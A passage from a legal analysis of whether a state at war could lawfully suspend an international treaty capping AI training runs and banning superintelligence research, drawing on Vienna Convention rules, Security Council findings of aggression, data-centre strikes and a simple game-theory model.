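The draft also mentions devices that would let the coalition's governing council disable chips remotely. The council takes such decisions by consensus, so an enemy with a seat on it could not lawfully use the devices on its own. But the enemy's intelligence services might try to take control of them. If that risk was real, the defender could remove the devices and still comply with the ceiling.

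### A ban on research aimed at superintelligence

The draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The restricted research includes better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. The draft allows research on particular applications, including robots for specific tasks. Most military AI research would probably count as application research, though work on the general models behind it would not.

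If an attack destroyed a defender's data centres or a blockade cut off its supply of chips, it might need to do banned research on how to train AI on scattered computers or make better chips at home. Such research could produce results in time to affect the war. The United States developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War and used it before the war ended.

Even so, the narrow reading would rarely allow suspension here. Research often fails, so a government would struggle to show that a particular project was necessary to stop an attack already under way. It would probably have to show that it had tried the permitted kinds of research, or had good reason to think them useless.

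Suspending this ban could also make the ceiling impossible to enforce after the war. A method developed during the suspension for training powerful models on unmonitored computers would still exist once the suspension ended, and other groups might get hold of it.

The ceiling would also fail to serve its purpose if a defender suspended only the research ban. Models improve through both more computation and better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. A defender that resumed research could therefore build much stronger models while staying below the ceiling. Although it would cover only one provision, the suspension could deprive the other parties of most of the treaty's intended benefit.

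### Obligations that cannot be suspended towards one party alone

If the treaty lets a state choose who receives the information in a register, the state can withhold it from its attacker and keep sending it to everyone else. It can also turn away one country's inspectors. But even a single forbidden training run or piece of research changes the position of every party, not just the attacker's.

Two rules in the Vienna Convention deal with similar situations but lead to different results. Under Article 58, some of the parties to a treaty may agree to suspend it among themselves, but unless the treaty provides for the suspension, they may not affect the other parties' rights. By that standard, a defender could hardly suspend a ceiling. Article 60 is more permissive. If a material breach by one state radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend the treaty "with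 respect to itself". Disarmament treaties are the usual example. Under this rule, innocent states may lose the benefit of a treaty because another state broke it.

Article 60 is a much better precedent when the attacker has exceeded the ceiling as well as started the war. A defender could argue that an invasion changes its position as radically as a breach would, but if the invader keeps to the ceiling throughout the war, nobody has broken the agreement on AI.

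Article 14 does not settle whether a state defending itself may suspend a limit on AI development towards states outside the war. The International Law Commission expected suspension towards such states to be the less common case, but it would be the normal case for a widely accepted ceiling on training. Article 14 is also subject to Article 6, under which a treaty is more likely to stay in force if many of its parties are outside the war.

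The interests of neutral states should therefore count in deciding whether a training run is proportionate. The Court's 1996 opinion supports this by analogy, because environmental harm also spreads beyond the states that are fighting. A defender that wants to suspend a ceiling should need stronger reasons than one that wants to expel the enemy's inspectors. The difficulty mostly disappears if the two states at war are the only parties to the treaty, but the ceiling would then not protect against a third country's training run.

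### Whether a limit that protects the defender can obstruct its defence

Development limits might be a special case because they are meant to protect the defender too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft starts from the claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. If that is true, no country can defend itself by building one, because doing so would expose its people to a greater danger than the invasion. Even the broad reading would not justify suspending the limit, since a state suffers no military disadvantage by forgoing a system that is likely to destroy it.

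As part of their obligations, the parties to the draft would recognise that superintelligence anywhere on earth threatens all of them. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as a ground for stopping the development of superintelligence, by military action as a last resort. A state that had signed such a text would have accepted self-defence as a reason to enforce the limits, so it would be awkward for that state to cite self-defence as a reason for exceeding them.

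The best answer is that the limits cover far more than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for error and for improvements in training methods. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the computation the ceiling allows. A defender that trained a model of that size with the same methods would break the treaty, but could plausibly deny that it was endangering anyone. The draft treaty tries to prevent this argument by assuming that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. But that assumption is itself a rule of the treaty, so the defender could seek to suspend it along with the ceiling.

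Governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. A government that expected to be conquered within weeks might accept a risk of that size, and the added risk from one training run could be much smaller. The Court's 1996 opinion gives such a government some support, because the judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It would be strange if international law left that question open but never allowed a threatened state to train a larger model.

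The comparison has limits. The Court declined to answer the question rather than giving permission, and it was not considering a state that had promised by treaty to refrain. Neutral countries would also bear the risk the government took, although they had not been attacked or asked.

Defence ministries may not judge the danger as the treaty's drafters did. In its memorandum, the Department of War tells American forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The memorandum concerns military adoption of AI, not superintelligence, but a ministry that already takes this view is unlikely to become more cautious when its country is invaded.

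Article 14 can therefore still allow a state to suspend some development limits, even when the danger is shared. It probably does not allow a state to suspend a ban on building superintelligence, at least if that state accepted the danger when it signed. A numerical ceiling is different, because a training run can exceed it and still resemble training that states have already done safely. The defending state should have to show that its run uses known methods at a familiar scale. But a government that is losing a war may want a model far stronger than any that exists, and it could not show this for such a run.

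## Who decides which side is the aggressor

Article 14 helps only a state that is really defending itself, and Article 15 restrains only a real aggressor, but in most wars both sides claim self-defence. In its commentary, the Commission left it mainly to the UN Security Council to decide which state is the aggressor, and the Council has hardly ever done so.

### The procedure in the commentary

In its commentary on Article 15, the International Law Commission explained that calling a state an aggressor depends on the definition of aggression and, "in terms of procedure", on the Security Council. The article itself does not mention the Council. The attacked state makes the accusation, and the Council later confirms or rejects it.

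The Commission left the accused state free to use the ordinary rules until the Security Council makes a finding, but it also wrote that an aggressor loses any right to suspend a treaty for its own benefit from the moment of the aggression. The period between the aggression and the finding is the "limbo" that supports Brownlie's argument about certainty.

The two statements are consistent if a state can lose a right before anyone can prove the loss. An invader would lose its right to suspend on the day it invaded, and a later finding would confirm this. The commentary gives this reading some support, because a finding of aggression can undo a notice that the aggressor gave earlier. A state that suspends a treaty before any finding is made therefore risks having the suspension undone.

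Caflisch took a different view in his introductory note, writing that Article 15 "presupposes" that the Security Council has identified the aggressor and that its application "remains suspended" until then. He left out the sentence about the aggressor losing the right from the moment of the aggression. If he is right and the Council never decides, Article 15 never applies, even to an obvious invasion.

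The choice between these readings would matter most to a court or arbitrator hearing the case years later without a Council finding. According to the commentary, a judge or arbitrator may assess whether the aggressor benefited, but the Commission did not add that they may also decide whether there was aggression. On Caflisch's reading, the judge or arbitrator would have to treat the invader like any other state at war. The wording of Article 15 supports the other reading, since it covers "a State committing aggression" and not only a state that the Council has found to be an aggressor. That reading is probably better, though a court would take Caflisch's view seriously because he was the special rapporteur who finished the text.

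### The Council's findings of aggression

Shinya Murase told the Commission in 2010 that the Council had never used the term "aggression", according to the International Law Commission's record. He was mistaken. In the 1970s and 1980s the Council condemned acts of aggression in a series of resolutions, most of them about South Africa under white minority rule. These are among the clearest:

| Date | Resolution | Whom the Council condemned | Target |
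|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1976 | 387 | South Africa | Angola |
| 30 June 1977 | 411 | Southern Rhodesia, a breakaway British colony | Mozambique |
| 23 November 1979 | 455 | Southern Rhodesia | Zambia |
| 21 June 1985 | 568 | South Africa | Botswana |
| 4 October 1985 | 573 | Israel | Tunisia |
| 6 December 1985 | 577 | South Africa | Angola |
| 25 April 1988 | 611 | Nobody by name, though Tunisia blamed Israel | Tunisia |

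None of these resolutions dealt with the aggressor's treaties, so there is no example of how a finding would work under Article 15.

Since then the Council has avoided the word even when the facts were plain. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council found a breach of international peace and security. A few weeks later it condemned "aggressive acts" by Iraq, but those were raids on embassies in Kuwait.

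The veto explains much of this. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from any of its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement. A finding of aggression falls under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block one against itself or an ally. In the resolutions listed above, no permanent member was willing to use its veto to protect the accused state. The United States, Israel's closest ally, abstained on both resolutions about Tunisia.

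If the United States and China made an agreement on AI, each could veto any Security Council finding that it was the aggressor. On Caflisch's reading, Article 15 could therefore never bind either of them against its will, but it could still bind a smaller party if no permanent member would use its veto to protect it.

Murase's example was the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Both claimed self-defence, and the Council refrained from choosing between them. In December 1991, more than three years after the fighting stopped, the UN Secretary-General reported that Iraq's attack of September 1980 could not be justified under the Charter. Murase feared that such cases would lead to confusion or abuse, and proposed replacing the article on self-defence with a clause that left the subject to other rules. If the Commission kept the article, he wanted the commentary to urge prudence in applying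 it, but the final commentary contains no such warning.

### Letters claiming self-defence

A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately, so the Council regularly receives claims it could rule on. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) contains the fullest catalogue of these reports, with more than 400 from October 1945 to the end of 2018, according to their summary, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*. A narrower table on the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council had only 94 entries by January 2019. The totals presumably differ because compilers disagree about which letters count as reports. Numbers have risen since. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight*.

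The Security Council hardly ever responds to claims of self-defence. *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) reports finding only one resolution that explicitly rejected such a claim, resolution 487 of 1981, which the Council adopted unanimously after Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. The resolution condemned a "clear violation of the Charter" but did not use the word aggression. The Council has no set practice for reviewing the letters in which states report acting in self-defence, and a Mexican delegate questioned whether it did anything with them beyond acting as "a filing office".

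Lewis and colleagues found that other governments also make no public response to most claims about the use of force, and they warn against treating this silence as agreement. Mexico (2025) made the same point in a paper on Article 51, blaming the silence largely on the Council's lack of transparency. Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, writes that silence amounts to acceptance only when the circumstances call for an objection, the silent state knows of the claim and is able to respond, and a reasonable time has passed. She argues that states outside the Council often lack the required knowledge, because they can be expected to know of a letter only once the UN Secretariat lists it in its published record of Council practice.

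Silence about the suspension of a treaty is easier to interpret than silence about a letter to the Security Council claiming self-defence. Article 9 requires notice of the suspension to the other parties, who may lose rights if they don't object in time. A government could therefore let an ally's suspension of a ceiling on training runs stand by ignoring the notice, though it might lose nothing by ignoring the same ally's letter to the Council.

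### Rival claims over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it sent the Security Council a letter that referred to Article 51 of the UN Charter and attached a speech by Vladimir Putin. Russia claimed self-defence partly on the ground that it was helping two "people's republics" in eastern Ukraine, which it had recognised as states three days earlier. Ukraine also claimed self-defence, with much better reason.

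On 25 February eleven members of the Council voted for a draft that deplored Russia's aggression, but Russia vetoed it. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural step that Russia could not veto. On 2 March the Assembly adopted resolution ES-11/1 by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, deploring "the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine". The process took a week, far less time than any court would take.

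The agreement did not last, although nothing about how the war began had changed since 2022. In February 2025 the United States voted against an Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine, which passed with only 93 votes. On the same day the Council adopted an American resolution that called for a swift end to the conflict and named no aggressor.

Russia's legal position depends on which of the two readings of Article 15 is correct. If the rule requires a finding by the Council, Russia could argue that it may suspend treaties under the ordinary rules, even though 141 states have called it an aggressor. If the rule applies from the moment of the aggression, Russia has been taking a legal risk with every treaty it has set aside because of the war.

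### Rival claims over Iran

The war over Iran is harder to fit into the Articles, because some states have been both attacker and victim. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, saying it acted to thwart imminent Iranian attacks. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In its letter to the Council, the United States (2025) described the bombing as necessary and proportionate action to defend itself and Israel, aimed only at the nuclear programme. Iran had already reported its own operations against Israel as self-defence, in a letter listed by the UN Digital Library.

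The fighting resumed on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces carried out almost 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's Supreme Leader. L'Orient Today reported that Iran called this "open armed aggression" at the UN and claimed self-defence under Article 51. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) describes the attack as both the latest stage of a conflict already under way and collective self-defence of Israel, citing events as far back as the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

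If the war began years ago, it matters much less who struck first in February. Article 15 covers only a conflict that "results from" the aggression, so a government that wants to avoid being called the aggressor has good reason to describe its attack as one episode in an older war. A judge would have to decide whether the fighting was one war or several before deciding who started each.

Iran had told the UN Security Council that it would strike only American bases and assets and would spare its neighbours, according to Iran Watch. It then hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai. On 11 March the Council adopted *Resolution 2817* (2026) by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on seven Arab states, affirmed the right of self-defence against these "armed attacks" and determined that they broke international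 law. It did not use the word aggression or mention the American and Israeli strikes. A Russian draft that called on all sides to stop, without assigning blame, did not get the nine votes it needed.

If the seven Arab states wanted to suspend a treaty under Article 14, the resolution would help them almost as much as a finding of aggression, because the Council had accepted that they were under armed attack. It would be less useful for applying Article 15 to Iran, because a strict reader could object that a breach of international law is not always aggression and that the Council chose its words carefully.

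Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises the resolution for judging Iran's response without judging what Iran was responding to. Whether a response is necessary and proportionate depends on the attack that came before it, so on this view the Council reached a legal conclusion without settling the main fact it depended on. The criticism is strong for the American bases but weaker for the gas complex and the hotel, because the states that owned them say they had attacked nobody. According to the United Nations' record, Bahrain later told the Council that it was "not a party to any conflict", and Kuwait said that it had not let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters to attack.

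In *The Best Available Self-Defense*, Khachatryan (2026) argues that Iran's first response in the war with Israel and the United States was lawful self-defence and that the American claim of self-defence was invalid. But he finds no legal defence for Iran's strikes on states that had not attacked it. He also argues that the ceasefire of 8 April ended the original armed attack, so neither side could use February's events to justify new force. Iran struck three tankers on 7 July, and the United States bombed Iran the same night. He regards the bombing as a reprisal, which the law forbids.

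If he is right, Iran could have relied on Article 14 against the United States on the first day of the war, and the United Arab Emirates could soon have relied on it against Iran. By July, perhaps neither the United States nor Iran could have relied on it against the other. A single finding that one state "is the aggressor" would poorly describe such a war. In principle the Articles allow for this, because they tie the restriction on an aggressor to a particular act and the conflict that results from it. In practice someone would have to divide the war into stages and rule on each, and the Council has shown no sign of wanting to do so.

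### Other bodies that could decide

When a veto blocks the Security Council, the natural substitute is the General Assembly. It adopted the definition of aggression on which Article 15 relies, and in 1951 it found that Communist China had engaged in aggression in Korea. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive. But the Charter gives the Council the task of determining whether an act of aggression has occurred, and the Assembly can normally only recommend. A vote like the one on Ukraine in March 2022 is good evidence for a judge or a neutral government, but it would not bind the accused state. The result would also depend on how much support the accused state has in the Assembly, and the United States and China each have many friends there.

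The International Court of Justice could give a more careful answer. As Verfassungsblog notes, Council findings do not bind the Court. But the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none, so the Court could not normally rule on a war between them unless the AI treaty gave it the power. Ukraine tried to bring Russia's invasion before the Court under the Genocide Convention. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia ignored the order. In 2024 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that the invasion broke the convention.

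The International Court of Justice has also been reluctant to use the word "aggression". In 1999 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda and asked the Court to find that Uganda had committed aggression. In 2005 the Court found a grave violation of the ban on force and rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence, but did not call the violation aggression. Two judges criticised the omission. A court asked to apply Article 15 would find it harder to avoid the term.

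Arbitrators have decided at least one case of this kind. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, and their peace agreement created a claims commission. In December 2005 the commission held that Eritrea had violated the UN Charter by attacking the town of Badme in May 1998, and rejected Eritrea's claim of self-defence. The award came more than seven years after the attack, and the commission could rule only because both governments had agreed to arbitration after the war.

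To convict a leader of aggression, a criminal court must find that the leader's state committed it. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, signed an agreement to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Its judges could find that Russia committed aggression without any decision by the Security Council, and an arbitrator in a treaty dispute might well follow that finding. The tribunal covers only that war, and Russia does not recognise it. The International Criminal Court can try aggression more generally, but it cannot try nationals of non-member states for that crime unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

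That leaves each government to judge for itself, which is what usually happens. Sievers and Daws expect states to go on defining permissible self-defence without direct input from the Council. This is less chaotic for treaties than it sounds, because neutral parties must also decide whether to accept a notice of suspension. The two enemies will disagree about who attacked, but if most of the neutral parties agree, their view will carry weight. An AI agreement with thirty members would benefit from this, but one between two states would have no neutral parties.

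### Sabotage of a data centre

A conflict over AI might well start with something less obvious than an invasion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone would have its project sabotaged by rivals before it succeeded. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sums up the methods as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies used for training.

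If a foreign agency secretly corrupts a model's training data and makes the model useless, the legal position depends mostly on how much damage the sabotage does. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, probably fall below the level of a use of force, so they do not give rise to a right of self-defence. Articles 14 and 15 would then not apply. The other Articles probably would not either, because they require an armed conflict. The victim might instead treat the sabotage as a breach of the AI treaty, if the treaty forbade interference, or respond with countermeasures that do not involve force.

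Sabotage that wrecks equipment is more serious. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but no state has formally asserted this. A state that did would still have to show that the sabotage was grave enough to justify self-defence, because the International Court of Justice held in its Nicaragua judgment that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which give rise to that right. The United States has long rejected this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal force. Two parties to the same AI treaty could therefore agree that hackers had destroyed a hall of chips and still disagree about whether the owner could rely on Article 14.

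A cyberattack would be even harder to classify as aggression. The 1974 definition lists invasion, bombardment, blockade and similar acts by armed forces. It also covers the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory, and the Security Council may add to the list, so destructive code could qualify. But the definition also lets the Council decide that an act was not grave enough. To claim self-defence against a particular state, the victim would first have to prove that state was responsible, which can take months when the attacker has worked through other people's computers.

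Drone strikes leave less doubt about what happened. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes how Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and how a third in Bahrain was damaged, apparently by a drone that hit nearby. SMEX says this was the first time anyone had deliberately targeted and damaged commercial data centres in an armed conflict, and cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Gulf sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026).

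Because companies often train and run models abroad, any AI treaty would face the question these strikes raise of which state has been attacked when a foreign-owned data centre is hit. The buildings belonged to an American company but stood on Emirati and Bahraini soil. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned tanker was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the ship did not fly the American flag. By the same reasoning, a strike on an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi is an attack on the Emirates. The United States could not claim self-defence in its own right, however important the model being trained there. It could act only as an ally, if the Emirates asked.

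### A strike on a rival's AI programme

The hardest self-defence claim to settle would come from a state that bombed a rival's data centres because it feared what the rival was about to build. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the idea of sabotage on this ground. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The essay replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression, because seeking total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and stopping it preserves a balance of power.

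Existing law gives this argument little support. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack "occurs". Most states, including the 120 or so in the Non-Aligned Movement, take that literally. The United States and some of its allies also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. But a training run is not even an imminent attack, because a state that intended to use the finished model as a weapon would still have to train it, test it and decide to use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves call the sabotage "preventive". Lawyers use that word for force against a more distant danger, which has the least support of all.

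The 1974 definition of aggression supports the same conclusion. The state that bombed would start out as the likely aggressor because it used force first, and under the definition no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. AI Frontiers concedes that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expects norms to adapt.

Supporters of a strike argue that the usual test of imminence assumes a threatened state can wait until an attack is about to begin and still defend itself. If a superintelligent system could disarm its rivals before they noticed, waiting would mean giving up the right of self-defence altogether. The logic is sound, but it depends on a prediction about a system that nobody has built. Israel made a similar argument about Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council rejected it unanimously.

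The Council has not been as firm since. It adopted no condemnation of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in March 2026 it did not address the renewed attack. A government planning to bomb a data centre could cite both as precedents, but they are weak. Azaria argues that other states' silence about a claim can help to change the law only when the claim is clear and consistent. In its letter of March 2026, the United States relied on past attacks, threats to American forces, shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the defence of Israel, as well as the nuclear programme, so a government's silence does not show which of these grounds it accepted, if any.

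The rival might also have been breaking the treaty. Suppose inspectors find that it has secretly exceeded the ceiling on training runs, and another party destroys the data centre. The breach gives the other parties a ground for suspending the treaty, but not a right to use force. Khachatryan makes this point about the ceasefire with Iran, where each side treated the other's breach as permission to attack. The lawful responses to a breach are limited to countermeasures without force. So the state that broke the ceiling could be the victim of aggression, with a right to suspend any parts of the treaty that obstructed its defence. That result is uncomfortable, but allowing force in response to a breach would let any party that suspected cheating start a war and claim to be defending itself.

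If the state that carried out the bombing were a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any finding against itself. If the state it bombed were also a permanent member, that state could veto any resolution approving the strike, and both could go on claiming self-defence indefinitely.

### An ally's claim of self-defence

Allies can also rely on Article 14, so a dispute between two states about who attacked whom can spread to all their allies. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that collective self-defence requires the attacked state to declare that it has been attacked and to ask for help. An ally therefore cannot decide on its own that another state needs defending and then suspend its treaties on that state's behalf.

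An ally's claim to collective self-defence also depends on whether the state it is helping was acting in self-defence. If Israel was the attacker in June 2025, the United States was not acting in collective self-defence when it joined in against Iran, because a state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. An ally might believe its partner's account in good faith, suspend a treaty limit on AI development, and learn years later that it never had the right to do so.

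Even a state that stays out of the fighting could be accused of aggression. Under the 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. This is presumably why Kuwait insisted that it had not allowed anyone to attack from its soil. The drafters had air bases and troops in mind, but a government could try to apply the rule to a country whose data centres ran the enemy's targeting software. The argument would be weak if the host did not know what the computers were doing, but stronger if it had agreed to their military use. A register of chips and inspections of data centres might supply the evidence.

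A state can also create an ally to defend, as Russia did with the two "people's republics" in Ukraine. Almost no other government recognised them, so the claim to be defending them won Russia little support abroad.

A war over Taiwan would divide opinion much more. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. If Chinese forces landed there and American forces intervened, the United States would probably claim collective self-defence. China would answer that Taiwan is part of China, that Article 51 protects only members of the United Nations, and that the United States made the first armed attack by one state on another. Most governments, including that of the United States, do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but many would still regard the landing as unlawful. Even if witnesses and satellite images established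 who fired first and where, they would not settle whether Taiwan counts as a state that others may defend, and China and the United States could each veto a Security Council resolution on that question.

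## What happens when both sides suspend

Even when the Security Council names a state as the aggressor, Article 15 bars that state from suspending a treaty only if the suspension benefits that state. The Commission never defined "benefit". For a limit on AI development, it could mean a military advantage, freedom from the burden of complying, or a lead in AI over the other parties.

### What counts as a benefit

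If only a military advantage counted as a benefit, Article 15 would not stop an aggressor from exceeding a ceiling on training runs to build a model for its banks and factories. Nothing in the article's wording supports so narrow a test. Counting any saved cost as a benefit would be too broad. Every obligation costs something to perform, if only the wages of the officials who escort inspectors, so almost every suspension would count as a benefit. Article 15 would then in effect bar every aggressor from using its war to set treaties aside, a rule the Commission rejected.

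For a limit on AI development, the most useful test of benefit is probably whether suspension gives the aggressor a lead in AI. A judge would ask whether the aggressor's AI is more capable, relative to the other parties', than it would have been under the limit. This test covers civilian as well as military models and excludes trivial savings.

The judge would also have to choose the date at which to assess the benefit. Article 15 applies if the effect "would be" to the aggressor's benefit, which suggests judging by what could be expected on the day of the suspension. But in its commentary, the International Law Commission also asks whether the aggressor "has benefited from setting aside its treaty obligations", which depends on what happened afterwards. The two tests lead to different results if the aggressor had a good chance of training a stronger model when it suspended the ceiling, but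 the training run failed and it gained nothing. The forward-looking test is better because, under the other one, neutral governments could not know whether the ceiling still applied until the run had finished.

Article 15 concerns the effect of the aggressor's own suspension. An aggressor that suspended the ceiling therefore benefited even if its victim also suspended it and trained a better model, because the aggressor would have been further behind had it not suspended.

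Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending a treaty only if the effect would benefit that state. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe for everyone, a state that suspends a ban on building it does not benefit. Read literally, Article 15 would then leave even an aggressor free to suspend the ban. A judge could avoid this absurd result by counting what the aggressor hoped to gain, though that stretches the word "effect" a little.

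Almost every suspension of a development limit would benefit the state that made it. A state with plenty of chips gains at least the option of a larger model. Secrecy is also a gain, although it is harder to value. However, an aggressor gains nothing by suspending a ceiling if it has no working data centres and cannot rent any abroad. It also gains nothing by refusing inspections of a site that the enemy has already destroyed, or by giving up its own right to see other countries' chip registers.

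To measure a lead exactly, the Security Council, a judge or an arbitrator would have to compare the aggressor's new model with the best one it could have trained within the ceiling. The aggressor would hold most of the evidence and keep much of it secret. Inspectors might have collected the rest, but they would have left when the aggressor suspended inspections. A tribunal could instead presume a benefit whenever an aggressor with enough chips suspends a ceiling, and let the aggressor try to disprove it. The commentary does not rule out such a presumption.

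### An invented war between three parties

In a hypothetical case, countries A, B and C have a treaty that caps training runs and provides for inspections of data centres. The treaty does not mention war. A and B have large data centres. A fires missiles at B's airfields and tells the Security Council that it acted in self-defence because B was about to attack. B fires back and also reports to the Council that it is acting in self-defence. A in fact had no lawful ground and is the aggressor, but C cannot know this yet.

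| Day | Event | Position under the Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A attacks, and both report self-defence | The treaty stays in operation (Article 3) |
| 3 | A's notice of suspension reaches B and C | The notice takes effect, and B and C may object (Article 9) |
| 4 | B's notice, citing Article 14, reaches A and C | The notice takes effect, and A and C may object |
| 5 | A and B each begin a three-month training run | Both have probably started too early |
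| 12 | C objects to both notices | Both disputes stay open until a settlement |
| 95 | Both runs finish | Both disputes are still open |

On Day 5 the two governments rely on the rule that a notice takes effect when the other parties receive it. But the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the notifying state may take the measure it announced if no objection arrives within a reasonable time. The natural reading is that the state must wait that long after the other parties receive the notice. A waited two days and B waited one. If a tribunal borrowed the Vienna Convention's usual three months, A should have waited until about Day 93, when its run was almost over. B could answer that a reasonable time is very short for a country under bombardment, and a tribunal might well agree, since the commentary says the length depends on the circumstances.

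C's objection on Day 12 does not stop either run. It obliges the states concerned to seek a peaceful settlement, but A can refuse arbitration and propose preliminary talks instead. C has a stronger position if the AI treaty already requires disputes to go to a court or arbitrators. Article 9 preserves existing duties to settle disputes, and the annex lists treaties on peaceful settlement among those likely to continue in wartime. Even then, a tribunal takes time to assemble. In the landmine dispute, about 20 weeks passed between Ukraine's notice and the other parties' reply. At that pace, an answer to A's notice would arrive on Day 143, almost seven weeks after both runs had finished.

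If A and B were the only parties, a valid suspension by B would release both from the ceiling, so even A, the aggressor, could train above it. But C is also a party. A still owes C compliance with the ceiling, so A's training run breaches that obligation whatever B has done. B has the same obligation to C, which has not attacked anyone. Unless B can show that the ceiling was incompatible with its defence, its own run breaches that obligation, even though B was entitled to suspend the ceiling towards A.

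Article 14 never applied to A. Whether Article 15 already applies depends on whether it has to wait for the Council, which is disputed. If Caflisch is right that it does, A can argue in the meantime that a war between two of the three parties justifies suspension under the ordinary factors. If he is wrong, A's notice had no legal effect when it arrived. Either way, nobody with authority tells A to stop before Day 95.

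C could have objected only to A's notice, but that would have meant deciding who attacked whom. Objecting to both protects C's rights but treats the victim the same as the aggressor. C might also conclude that the ceiling no longer protects it and begin its own run. By Day 30, all three states could still be parties to the treaty while none of them observed it.

### Why each side might suspend first

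A small model shows why A and B might both start training even if each would prefer that neither did. The numbers are invented and represent how good each government thinks the outcome is for itself, with A's number first.

| | B keeps the limit | B suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A suspends it | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will keep the limit with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it keeps the limit and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it suspends. Keeping the limit is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half, and suspending is better when *p* is below one half. At one half, the two choices are equal. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual suspension can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

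Suppose that when the war begins, A is 80 per cent confident that B will keep the limit. Keeping the limit is then worth 2.4 to A, and suspending it 1.8. B then reports to the Security Council that it is acting in self-defence. Any state that meant to suspend under Article 14 would send such a report, but Article 51 of the UN Charter requires one from every state that uses force in self-defence, so most states that meant to keep the limit would send one too. If nine in ten of the states that meant to keep the limit would report, A's confidence should fall only to about 78 per cent, and A should still keep the limit.

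A report that complains about the AI treaty is different. If every government planning to suspend would write one, but only one in six of those planning to keep the limit would, A's confidence in B should fall to 40 per cent. Restraint is then worth 1.2 to A and suspension 1.4, so A suspends. B can work this out in advance, which lowers B's confidence in A. A claim of self-defence therefore harms the treaty most when a government links it to the limit.

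Article 15 could in principle change this calculation by making suspension worse for an aggressor. Suppose A would lose one point from a later ruling. If A is 40 per cent confident in B, restraint becomes the better choice only if A thinks such a ruling is more than 20 per cent likely. Given the Council's record, a permanent member would put the chance far lower, and a government that sincerely believes it is the victim would put it lower still.

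In the model, a government prefers mutual restraint to being the only one to suspend. Some governments would rather suspend alone, especially if they were losing. If suspending alone were worth 4 instead of 2, A would do better by suspending whether or not B did, even if A were confident that B would keep the limit. The model also treats the two decisions as simultaneous and final. In reality B might notice A's run in its first week, from satellite pictures of a data centre or from its power use, and start its own a week behind. B would then lose much less by having kept the limit than it does in the model, and waiting would be more attractive. But this requires each side to be able to observe the other's data centres, and a state that suspends a ceiling will often suspend inspections at the same time.

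### What a late ruling can undo

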